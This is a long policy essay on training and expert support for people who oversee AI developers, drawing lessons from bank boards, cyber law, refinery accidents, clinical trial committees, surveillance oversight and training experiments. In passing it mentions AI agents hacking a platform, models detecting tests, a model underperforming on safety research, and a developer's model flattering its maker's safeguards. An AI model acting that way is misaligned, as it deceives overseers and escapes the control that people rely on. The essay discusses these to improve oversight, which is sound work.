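The financial crisis revealed weaknesses in how bank boards worked and in their members' qualifications. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *EBA and ESMA provide guidance to assess the suitability of key function holders* explains that EU lawmakers responded with rules on who may run and supervise a bank. The EU's banking and securities markets authorities, EBA and ESMA, set out the details in their *Final report on guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2021). The guidelines cover each director's honesty, independence of mind and available time. They also require the board to have adequate "collective knowledge, skills and experience", and the bank to devote enough people and money to training.

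A collective duty lets a bank's directors specialise. One may know credit risk, another accounting and a third computer systems, though each still needs an up-to-date understanding of the bank's business and main risks. This suits a board committee at an AI developer, where one member might understand model evaluations while another knows how companies hide bad news from their directors.

According to PwC Legal, new members should receive their induction within one month of taking up the post and complete it within six. The bank writes its own training policy, so the rules don't set a number of hours or require an exam. The bank assesses whether its directors are suitable, and its supervisor can challenge the result or remove a director who falls short. Removal is a much stronger sanction than a pension trustee usually faces for skipping the toolkit.

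The authorities have since proposed adding AI to what boards must know. EBA (2026) consulted on revised guidelines from February to 25 May 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* notes that the draft adds cyber resilience and the oversight of AI systems to the competence a board must collectively have. PwC Legal adds that induction and training would have to cover the AI technologies the bank uses. If the final guidelines keep this training requirement, a bank that buys an AI model will have a clearer duty to train its directors in AI than the White House accord places on the company that built the model.

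Under the draft, a bank should also reassess whether the people concerned are still suitable if something happens that suggests money laundering. A developer could require a similar review after an incident. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's committee could have asked whether its members knew enough about containment to judge the repairs.

Assessing collective suitability becomes a formality when a board only has to fill in a chart. The guidelines include a template that lists directors on one side and areas of knowledge on the other. A board of seven can have a tick in every area and still have only one person who understands each. If the computer expert is away, or too friendly with the head of technology, nobody else may know what to ask. A chair could check for this by asking a second director to explain the expert's last objection.

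### Cyber risk

Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive requires members of management bodies to take training in cybersecurity, a technical subject that many directors used to leave to specialists. The directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. The training is meant to enable members to identify cyber risks and assess how their organisation manages them, including the effects on its services. Members must also approve the organisation's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and they can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures.

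The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms. Article 5 requires members of a firm's management body to keep their knowledge of computer-related risk up to date, in part through regular training that matches the level of risk. It does not set a number of training hours or require an exam. National authorities enforce the law, and each country decides on the penalties.

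The best feature of NIS2 is that it links training to a decision. A director who has to approve a security plan has an immediate reason to learn what it should contain. But the law allows very superficial courses. A company could show its directors the same video on suspicious emails it shows all staff. They would learn how to avoid a mistake in their own work, but not how to judge whether a hospital could keep treating patients after losing its records system. A more useful exercise would give directors the company's real recovery plan and ask them when staff last tested it, how long the recovery took and what failed.

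Lawmakers would also need to be careful if they copied the term "management body" into AI law. The term covers directors, but it would probably not cover the trustees who elect Anthropic's directors.

### Reactors and refineries

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a reactor technology course for electricity company executives who run nuclear plants. It takes several weeks, far longer than any of the pension or bank inductions, and covers how a reactor works and how its safety systems keep it under control. No law requires them to attend. Most of them are managers, so the course is better evidence of how much training busy senior people can make time for than of how to prepare an outsider. An overseer with several weeks could learn much more than vocabulary, but few of the retired generals and serving chief executives on developers' boards are likely to have that much time.

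The oil industry began paying more attention to what its leaders knew about safety after two accidents in 2005. In March, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had treated its improving injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a refinery will explode. The panel recommended that BP make sure its executives knew enough about process safety, which means preventing major fires, explosions and leaks. It also recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board.

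In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot north of London and exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch meant to stop the flow failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place. Regulators and the industry later agreed on principles that call for boards to have competence in process safety, and training companies now sell directors courses on it.

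These accidents show what such a course should teach. A director could not have known about the padlock, but she could have learned to ask whether anyone had tested the backup switch and checked that it still worked afterwards. At BP, she would have needed to know that a falling injury rate was the wrong measure of the risk of a major accident. An AI overseer can make the same mistake by taking a model's high rate of refusing harmful requests as evidence that it won't break out of a test environment.

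Immersion courses can also become formalities. A certificate from a famous university may discourage colleagues from questioning its holder, even after the technology has changed. A course on reactors can stay useful for years because reactors change slowly, but an overseer who studied AI evaluations in early 2025 would have learned little about models that detect when they are being tested. Teachers from the industry may also pass on its blind spots.

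### Clinical trial committees

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee, a small panel independent of the people running the trial, can look at the results for each group of patients while the trial continues. If the drug is clearly harming patients, or clearly working, the committee can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial early. The sponsor makes the decision, so the committee is in a similar position to an overseer who can object to a release but doesn't run the company.

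Most members of clinical trial data monitoring committees are doctors or statisticians, so the committees rely more on selection than on training. In its 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration considers it highly desirable for some members to have served on such a committee before. It also allows for ethicists and patient advocates in some trials, but sets no course or exam for any member.

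Members of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee prepare by meeting before the trial begins. They go through the trial plan and agree a charter, which sets out what data they will see, how often, and what would lead them to recommend stopping. A patient advocate at this meeting has to learn why a trial can't stop as soon as a result looks good. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the statisticians use a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the committee looks at the accumulating results five times, at equal intervals, and applies the test each time, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%.

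Checking a trial's data repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive, so statisticians demand much stronger evidence early in the trial. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, stopping for benefit at the first of five checks requires a p-value below about 0.000005, while the fifth requires one below about 0.04. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The monitoring committee can still recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence, because patients could die while it waits for certainty.

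AI developers also test the same model repeatedly. If a developer reruns a safety test on each new version and reports the first one that passes, the pass is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Overseers could agree before testing starts how many attempts count and which results would make them ask for a delay. It would then be harder to persuade them to change their minds on launch day.

Committees of this kind become formalities when members stop expecting to use their power. After several uneventful reviews, members may recommend "continue as planned" out of habit, and a patient advocate may defer to the statistician. A chair can make this less likely by asking the advocate to speak first.

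### The designs compared

| Who learns, and when | Time | Content | Test | Refresher | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension trustees, on appointment | No set hours; six months to reach the standard | Law, funding, investment, the scheme's documents | None required; the toolkit has tests | Yearly review of gaps | Regulator can remove an unfit trustee |
| Bank directors, on appointment | No set hours; induction starts within one month and ends within six | The bank's business, governance and risks | No exam; the bank and its supervisor assess suitability | Under the bank's own policy | Supervisor can remove an unsuitable director |
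| Directors under NIS2 and DORA, while in office | No set hours | Cyber risk and its effects on services | None | Regular under DORA; countries decide under NIS2 | Countries set the penalties |
| Executives on nuclear and process safety courses, when their company sends them | Several weeks at MIT; process safety courses vary | Reactor technology, or the causes of major accidents | None in law | None in law | None in law |
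| Trial committee members, before the trial | No set hours | The trial's plan, data and stopping rules | None | None required | None tied to training |

The wording of a duty affects how easily people can satisfy it on paper. Pension trustees must understand how their scheme is funded, so a trustee who doesn't is breaking the law even if she has passed every training module. Under NIS2, the duty is to take training, so a director who sat through a poor course has a much better defence. A charter for AI overseers could follow the pension rule and require them to understand the main safety documents, with the course as one way to gain that understanding.

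None of these rules requires learners to find a mistake in a real document before they vote on one. The toolkit's fictional board most resembles an overseer's work, and the trial committee's first meeting most resembles the decision. A developer could combine the two by giving new overseers an old risk report with the outcome removed and asking what they would have wanted to know before the release.

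## Who should teach overseers, and when they need experts beside them

The exercise with an old risk report depends on who picks the report. The developer's staff know which report contained the most instructive mistake, but they may prefer to use another. An outside teacher would gladly use that report but may never have seen it. The same trade-off between knowledge and independence applies to the rest of the course and to the experts whom overseers consult afterward.

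### Five kinds of teacher

| Teacher | Access to secret material | How current | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Full | Know the newest models and tests | None |
| An independent institute, such as a university | Only what the developer shares | Often months behind | High, if the developer does not choose it |
| External evaluators | Partial, under contract | Know the latest testing methods | Moderate, because they need the developer's permission to test |
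| A union or professional body | Usually none | Weak on AI, strong on dealing with managers | High, but it has interests of its own |
| Fellow overseers | Full within one company, little across companies | Know recent decisions | Varies, and they may share bad habits |

The developer's staff have to teach some lessons, because only they can explain unpublished tests or passages cut from a public report. But an overseer who learned about containment only from the containment team will struggle to notice when that team leaves something out.

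Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) supervises how the police and intelligence agencies use surveillance powers. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* recounts a BBC report that MI5, the domestic security service, gave IPCO false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent. IPCO changed a draft report as a result, and later said that MI5 had misled it.

External evaluators know more than a university about current tests, but they have an interest in defending their own reports, so one evaluator could teach from another's report. Fellow overseers can share their experience of getting missing documents from reluctant managers. IPCO's technical advisers meet their counterparts from other countries at regular conferences. Confidentiality and competition law would limit what a member of OpenAI's committee could tell an Anthropic trustee, but the two could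 still compare methods.

It would be sensible for the overseers to choose an outside teacher for general method and disputed questions, and for the developer's staff to teach the confidential details with that teacher present. The developer can pay for all of it, as British employers pay safety representatives' wages while they attend courses that unions choose.

### Economics lessons for American judges

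A course for American judges suggests how much teaching can affect later decisions. The legal scholar Henry Manne started the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. Judges studied economics intensively for two weeks while staying at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families welcome. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled writing to eleven major corporations, stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law, and receiving $10,000 from each.

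*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) examined whether the course changed judges' rulings. Judges who never attended were too different to serve as a comparison, so the study compared how each attending judge's rulings changed after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. For about a decade, the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the kinds of cases a judge heard should not have changed much after the course. The data covered about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences.

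After the course, appeal judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges sent convicted defendants to prison about 6 points more often, even though the course did not emphasise criminal law. Appeal judges also used more economic language in their opinions, but no more statistical language, and possibly less. They seem to have learned a way of looking at cases without becoming more comfortable with numbers.

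The agency result is uncertain, partly because the judges' votes were already moving in the same direction in the three years before they attended. This trend disappears in some versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues can't rule out that judges signed up because their views were changing. The agency result itself disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The study measures only short-run effects on judges who chose to attend.

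The study examined a single two-week course, so we can only infer that the choice of teacher matters. Prison sentences for drug crimes rose by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant, while sentences for other crimes rose by 8. This supports the inference because Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, wanted to legalise drugs, but the gap could also be chance. The study also cites research by Azgad-Tromer and Talley, who found that utility regulators set prices closer to standard financial theory after a course in finance.

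Manne's lecturers taught only mainstream economics. A developer's course could likewise be accurate and still change how overseers vote. If its lecturers kept returning to the idea that any delay hands the lead to a less careful rival, a trustee might later apply that idea to a decision about containment that nobody mentioned in class. Asking her whether the course was fair would probably not reveal this influence, since judges appointed by both parties praised Manne's course.

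Inviting a few critics to teach would not be enough either. Manne's programme included liberal economists, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, observed that they taught only harmless topics such as supply and demand. Planners of a course for AI overseers should check who teaches the contested parts. The course is not balanced if a critic gets an hour on confidence intervals while a developer's head of product explains when to delay a launch.

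### An expert on the committee

Appointing someone who already knows the subject is quicker than training a whole committee. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule to encourage public companies to appoint accounting experts to their audit committees. A company must disclose whether its audit committee has a "financial expert" and, if not, explain why. If it has one, it must name the expert and disclose whether that person is independent of management.

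The rule requires the expert to have five attributes: an understanding of accounting principles, the ability to assess how a company applies them to estimates, experience with accounts about as complex as the company's, an understanding of the controls over financial reporting, and an understanding of the audit committee's job. An AI version could replace the accounts with model evaluations and still require the expert to understand the committee's job, because even an excellent researcher may not know what a safety committee can do.

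The SEC first proposed requiring experts to have prepared or audited accounts. Many companies objected that too few people would qualify. In industries with unusual accounting, such as insurance, almost everyone with the right experience might have ties to a competitor. The SEC therefore also accepted people who analyse or evaluate accounts, or who actively supervise such work. It thought that financial analysts, for example, would bring "a healthy dose of skepticism". Ties to competitors are a bigger problem for AI developers than for insurers, since relatively few companies have built frontier models. A charter that followed the SEC's approach would also accept as experts people who have tested such models or reviewed other people's tests.

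Some companies feared that a named expert would seem to carry more of the blame than her colleagues, which could discourage good candidates. The SEC responded with a safe harbour. Perkins Coie's *Financial Experts and Codes of Ethics* explains that the title alone does not add to the expert's duties or liability, or change those of the other members, who remain just as responsible for the accounts.

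In 2022 the SEC proposed a similar rule for cybersecurity, requiring companies to describe any expertise their directors had. It dropped this requirement from the final rules, which the commissioners passed by three votes to two the next year (Cooley, *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). One critic had objected that cyber specialists are scarce and companies would struggle to recruit them for boards. The SEC (2023) replied that the proposal would have required companies to disclose any experts they had, but not to recruit them.

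The SEC's reason for dropping it, quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Risk Management and Incident Disclosure Regulations*, was that directors with broad skills in risk management often oversee technical matters well without being specialists. The National Association of Corporate Directors, which speaks for directors and so had an interest in the outcome, was pleased. Inside Cybersecurity quotes its view that interfering with the composition of boards in this area was "regulatory overreach", and that management was the right level at which to disclose expertise. Neither rule shows whether experts improve oversight. Answering that would take studies of company results.

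### Does an AI developer's board need an AI expert?

In *Board Oversight of AI* (2026), Gesser, Juergens and Regner, three lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue for generalist directors. They think few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the other qualities a public company's director needs, and that AI is fundamental enough to justify a dedicated seat at only a very small percentage of companies. A board that creates such a seat may also face questions about why it has no expert on, say, political risk. They still think that companies should appoint a good candidate if they find one, and that every director needs basic AI literacy.

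An AI developer is one of the few companies where AI is fundamental, so part of this argument does not apply to it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic's trust because it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, which would make its lack of specialists more serious.

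Generalists can do a lot of the work. Nobody needed to understand fuel systems to ask for the Nimrod's list of open hazards, and a former general or central banker has presumably seen many subordinates avoid a question. Generalists usually have more trouble judging the answer. A generalist can ask how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability, but if they reply that they used "standard scaffolding and a reasonable token budget", she may not know whether that was a strong effort or a weak one, and so not follow up. When a company's main product is the hazard, somebody on the committee should know enough to ask a follow-up question.

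The OpenAI Foundation gave a similar reason for appointing Paul Christiano, saying that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

### Deference and conflicts of interest

Gesser and colleagues warn that other directors may defer too much to an expert and gradually lose their reasons to learn about AI. Suppose an expert has a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a report, and each of her four colleagues has a 30% chance. If they all read it independently, the chance that at least one of them spots the flaw is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 93%. If the colleagues leave the reading to the expert, the chance falls to 70%. The true loss would be smaller because real readers' judgments are not independent, particularly if they all took the same course. A committee can preserve the benefit of having several readers by having members write down their concerns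 before the expert speaks.

Experts also bring conflicts of interest. Many have worked in the technology industry, and may own shares in AI companies or have commercial ties to them. The usual remedy is recusal, but Christiano's recusals as a US government adviser cover all model evaluations, so the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

These recusals do not apply to his seat on OpenAI's committee. There he may have to judge alignment methods he helped develop, at a company where he once led alignment research. This experience probably makes him better at assessing the evidence, but his colleagues would find it hard to tell if he was too generous to an idea he had worked on. If he stepped aside each time the subject came up, the committee would lose his expertise when it needed it. Having a second expert with a different history would help more.

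Anthropic's trust has already lost experts for reasons like these. Jason Matheny left over a potential conflict of interest. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the trust had not replaced him or Christiano, its two AI safety specialists.

### Hired advisers

Advisers can supply knowledge that no committee member has, and a committee can choose a different adviser for each problem. American audit committees must have the authority to engage their own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them, according to the summary *SEC Issues Final Rules for Audit Committees of Listed Companies*. A developer could write both provisions into its safety committee's charter.

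Under the Hertie ruling in Germany, board members must understand ordinary business for themselves. The law is less demanding in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. As Gesser and colleagues explain, a director there who relies in good faith on officers, employees or carefully selected experts is "fully protected", as long as she reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. She can therefore rely on the company's own chief technology officer. If his briefing is mistaken and the company releases a dangerous model as a result, she may still be safe from a lawsuit.

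Advisers can't replace training, because somebody has to notice when the committee needs an adviser. The trustees in the Groocock pension case called in their adviser too late. An adviser also answers the question the committee asks, using the documents she receives, so a lay member needs to know enough to see when the question is too narrow.

### A standing technical panel

Britain's surveillance overseers have a standing panel of technical advisers. The judicial commissioners at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) are serving or retired judges who must approve surveillance warrants, and most have no technical background. Section 246 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, chairs it, and IPCO (2026) has reappointed her for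 two more years.

Computer Weekly describes a panel of six members, three academics and three people from the defence industry or intelligence services. Each is contracted for 20 days a year, or 120 days in total, though Calder works more. The panel's first chair, Bernard Silverman, put its resources at around one person-year. Its members advise the commissioners, watch for new technology and join inspections. In 2019 they helped inspectors who spent 48 days at MI5 after it had mishandled data collected under warrant. Calder explains that an inspector may know what she wants to find out without knowing the technology, so a panel member helps her phrase the question or understand the answer.

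The panel has also developed a three-tier AI training programme for commissioners and staff, which makes it an example of a teacher with access to secrets, current knowledge and some independence. Its own members had to spend a lot of time studying the Act, according to Calder, who found it hard going. A machine learning researcher who joins a safety committee will also need to learn company law and what the charter allows.

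Members need the highest security clearance. They have the legal power to demand documents but have never used it. Calder prefers to rely on trust. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International replies that MI5 hid its failures for years, so overseers must verify. Critics also think the panel is too close to the agencies. At least two of its current members had careers at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ briefs the panel on AI. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page lists members' interests, but the Commissioner decides which advice the public sees.

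IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* states that the panel's advice can't constrain the Commissioner, and that the panel's remit excludes law, partisan politics and moral philosophy. The judges make the decisions, and they can do so without consulting the panel. Computer Weekly understands that the Commissioner did not consult the panel before approving a controversial secret order against Apple in January 2025.

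An AI developer's overseers could set up a similar panel or share one with other companies' overseers. The panel's charter should list the decisions on which overseers must consult it, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The charter should also bar management from vetoing members on security grounds. IPCO tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on the Act, as its head of investigations, but abandoned the appointment after MI5 objected that his work with privacy groups made him untrustworthy. A court later found that the government had refused his clearance unfairly.

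### AI models as reading aids

Overseers will probably ask AI models for help whether or not anyone trains them to do it. Mowshowitz's article on Anthropic's share filing links to charts that somebody made from the filing's data using Claude, Anthropic's own model. A model can define a term, list the claims in a risk report, or compare this year's thresholds with last year's. Comparing thresholds is a good place to start, because it is tedious for a person and easy to check. Summaries are riskier, because an overseer can check each sentence against the report but won't find out what the summary left out unless she reads the report herself.

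The problem is worse when the model comes from the company she oversees. The company decided how to train the model, so it may describe the company's safeguards too favorably, even if nobody intended that. The model may also be the subject of the report. If it underperformed on her questions, as Astra did on safety research, she would get a thin answer and might conclude that the report had few weaknesses. The company may also be able to read her questions, so managers could learn what she plans to object to before the meeting.

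Overseers have no obvious reason to expect a competitor's model to favour the developer, but the developer won't want its confidential reports on a competitor's servers. Overseers could instead use a model that anyone can download, running on a computer their adviser controls. It may be weaker than the best commercial models, but it doesn't need to match them to detect that a threshold has changed. It could still miss the same problems as the developer's model, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

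The adviser should test any model before the committee relies on it. She could take an old risk report, plant ten errors in it, such as a missing sample size or a deleted limitation, and ask the model to find them. Even if it finds all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of similar errors, as in any test with ten trials and no failures. She should also give it the report without the planted errors, because a model that reports ten serious flaws in every document would not help the committee decide on a launch.

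## What training changes in knowledge and judgement

An adviser can test an AI model by planting errors in an old risk report and counting how many the model finds. The same test would work on people who have just taken a course, but many course providers only ask them whether they enjoyed it. Researchers often judge training on a scale with four levels, which the American training expert Donald Kirkpatrick devised. Bartnicka, Kabiesz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Employers and H&S Services*, apply it to safety courses:

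- **Satisfaction**: whether people liked the course
- **Learning**: whether they know more, or can do more, at the end of it
- **Behaviour**: whether they act differently at work
- **Results**: whether the organisation does better, for example by having fewer accidents

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A trustee might enjoy a lecture on how testers draw out a model's abilities and pass a quiz on it, but still not ask at the next meeting how hard the testers tried. Even if she asks, the release may be no safer. The confidence that British pension trustees reported after using their toolkit is evidence that they were satisfied with it, not that they learned from it.

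No published experiment seems to have tested training for overseers of an AI developer. The evidence on learning and behaviour comes from people who do related tasks, some much closer to an overseer's than others.

### Econometrics for Pakistani officials

The closest match is a randomised trial at an academy for civil servants in Pakistan, reported in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021). The trial taught officials how to tell whether a policy causes an effect or merely accompanies it, and about 200 took part. They had only just entered the service, through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year, although the paper calls them "deputy ministers" and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well past the start of their careers. They were probably younger than most members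 of a safety committee, and more used to studying.

Each official chose one of two books, and a lottery weighted towards that choice decided which one they received. The books were *Mastering 'Metrics*, an undergraduate introduction to causal inference, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as a placebo. Both groups wrote one essay summarising their book and another on how they would apply it in their job, and the best writers won vouchers worth up to $150. About four months after receiving the books, each group met online for presentations, a video lecture by the book's author and a discussion. Because both groups did the same kinds of work for the same rewards, any difference between them should come from what they studied.

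The officials who studied econometrics scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the placebo group in research methods, and 0.5 higher in public policy, on the academy's own assessments some months later. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.8 moves an average student ahead of 79% of the placebo group. This is fairly strong evidence that the officials learned a good deal, because the academy set these assessments for its regular courses without the researchers' involvement. Scores for teamwork did not change.

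Mehmood and colleagues also tested how the officials used evidence. Six months after sending out the books, they asked each official whether schools in a small town should treat children for worms or build computer labs, and nudged everyone towards the computers. Then they showed the officials a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming raised people's hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later, and asked again. Support for deworming rose from 40% to 80% among trained officials. The placebo group mostly kept their earlier beliefs, and a few moved away from the evidence. Trained officials who had already expected an effect above 13% did not switch to deworming, which suggests that the others were responding to the number and not just trying to please the researchers.

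Many training studies measure only a simulated choice like this one, but there is also some evidence from the officials' real work. Conference slides by Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), which have the same title as the paper, report the funding recommendations officials made in their jobs a year after the training. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend money for the policy with trial evidence, and recommended three times as much. Their recommendations did not differ from other officials' for policies where the researchers had shown them no such evidence.

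These results warrant caution. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered the trial publicly, in an entry also titled *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, more than 18 months after the deworming exercise. Registering a plan before collecting data stops researchers from picking the outcomes that happened to work, but a plan registered this late can't do that for the first group of officials. A second trial, with 230 tax officers, could show whether the results hold elsewhere. As of January 2023, the researchers had collected its data but not analysed them.

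A bigger problem for anyone planning a course for overseers is that the deworming exercise didn't test whether officials could tell a good trial from a bad one. The trained officials became readier to act on a randomised trial, but the summary was two sentences long and gave no sample size, margin of error or location. A careful reader would have asked for all three before spending public money. A safety committee needs the ability to judge a test more than a readiness to act on one, because a developer's report will almost always cite a test. A course that taught overseers to trust any result from an external evaluator could leave them easier to persuade than before.

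### Reading probabilities

Courses on a single kind of calculation have produced large gains in half an hour. One example is Bayesian reasoning, which shows why most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches 90% of bad runs. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only about 5% of people without instruction got such problems right when the problems were stated as probabilities. About 25% did when they were stated as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, such as "90 out of 100".

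One example is a prenatal test for Down syndrome that detects 75% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 300 of 10,000 pregnancies are affected, only 225 of the 710 positive results, or about 32%, are correct.

Steib and colleagues randomly assigned 515 German students of law or medicine to one of four short computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average, including a worked example and an exercise with individual feedback. One taught students to convert probabilities into natural frequencies. Another added a diagram called a double tree, which splits the 10,000 pregnancies into affected and unaffected, splits each of those by test result, and then joins the branches again to show all the positives together. The tests gave students only probabilities, so they had to do the conversion themselves. These are the estimated shares of correct answers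 for a student with average school grades in mathematics:

| Course | Before | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| Natural frequencies | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Natural frequencies with double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% |

The untrained students improved by 11 percentage points, perhaps because they had already practised on some of the same problems. Without a comparison group, a course provider would have attributed that gain to the training. Over eight weeks, the advantage over untrained students fell from 30 points to 9 with natural frequencies alone, and from 46 points to 32 with the double tree. The effects of two courses of similar length on the same subject can therefore fade at very different rates, and a test on the last day would have missed much of the difference.

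An earlier experiment found a similar contrast. *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, 2001) compared people who learned to build natural frequencies with people who learned to put probabilities into a formula. Both groups could apply their method to new problems, but the natural-frequency group improved more at first and kept more of that improvement.

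The double tree also suits a mixed committee because it was the only one of the four courses that worked equally well for students with strong and weak grades in mathematics. The law students, who resemble lay overseers more than the medical students do, had lower mathematics grades and did worse throughout. But even they were paid volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, who were used to taking exams.

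The tests were also easier than an overseer's work in one respect, because every problem included all the numbers needed. A slide in a board meeting may show only that a monitor catches 90% of bad runs, and the overseer has to notice that the false alarm rate and the base rate are missing.

### Finding the flaw in a study

Senior people without scientific training often miss what is wrong with a piece of evidence. Since 1993, American federal judges have had to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and many state courts follow the same approach. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. They overwhelmingly supported judges having this role, but only about one in twenty clearly understood what an error rate is, or what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, although both are among the criteria for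 the decision.

In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study as evidence in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read a sound version of the study, and others read one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to the judges' decisions. Neither study tested a course, so they show only the problem that training would have to solve. But these judges resemble lay overseers more closely in age, status and the kind of decision they make than any of the people in the training experiments do.

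The most relevant test of whether training helps comes from medical publishing. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned peer reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* to a workshop, a home-study package, or no training, and then sent them papers with nine major errors planted in each. After training, both trained groups found about three errors on average, while the untrained group found about two. Six months later, the trained groups no longer had a clear advantage.

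Finding three of nine errors instead of two is a useful gain, but it still leaves six undetected. These reviewers also knew their field, as an expert member of a safety committee would, and a lay member might start from a lower level. The results may differ from those of Steib's students because the students practised one calculation with the same steps every time, whereas a reviewer has to search for errors without knowing what kind they are. Committees can probably expect quicker gains from teaching a specific check, such as asking how many trials produced a 0% failure rate, than from teaching people to be critical in general.

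### An hour on forecasting

Overseers also make predictions. A decision to release a model depends on how likely someone is to misuse it, or how soon an attacker will get past its safeguards. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence community, tested whether a short course makes people better at estimating such chances. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports results from four years of these tournaments, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events around the world. The course took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened.

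In each year, the trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A person who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. An improvement of 10% would bring this down to 0.081, the score for a forecast of about 71.5%. That is a small change in any one forecast, but a worthwhile one for an hour's training. Practice also improved accuracy.

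Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training, letting forecasters work in teams, and putting the best forecasters together each improved calibration and resolution. Better calibration means that events people rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A committee already works as a team, but it would lose some of the benefit if its members waited for the chair to speak first.

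The forecasters had a big advantage over AI overseers, because they soon learned whether they were right. An overseer who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely learns almost nothing from a year without one. She could get feedback on smaller questions, such as whether an external evaluator will get past a new safeguard within three months. AISI got this kind of feedback when two models broke its Zero Energy range sooner than it had predicted.

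The volunteers also chose to forecast in their spare time, so they were presumably more motivated than a director who takes a course because her company requires it.

### Checking the work of AI systems

Most recent experiments on people who check AI output have tested the help people receive, and only a few have tested training. The experiments on help still matter for training, because overseers will use AI models to read reports and a course has to teach them what help to ask for. People checking an AI's answer can accept it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance).

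*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which raters judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. Different groups got different kinds of help from an AI assistant. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it told them its verdict and its confidence, but not when it showed them only search results and passages of evidence. Showing only this evidence also gave the best results when the researchers combined human and AI ratings. An overseer could apply this by asking a model to quote every passage in a risk report that bears on a claim, and waiting until she has reached her own judgement before asking it whether the claim is true.

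Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. In one of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw an AI's answer, but adding an explanation made them only more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent safety report could plausibly affect a committee in the same way.

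Explanations do not always have this effect. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* found that written explanations gave the best results of any kind of help tested. People accepted more of the AI's correct answers and overruled more of its wrong ones. This may be because LSAT questions test reasoning in words, so a reader can check an explanation step by step. If so, an overseer should get more from an explanation of an argument she can follow than from one of a technical result she cannot check.

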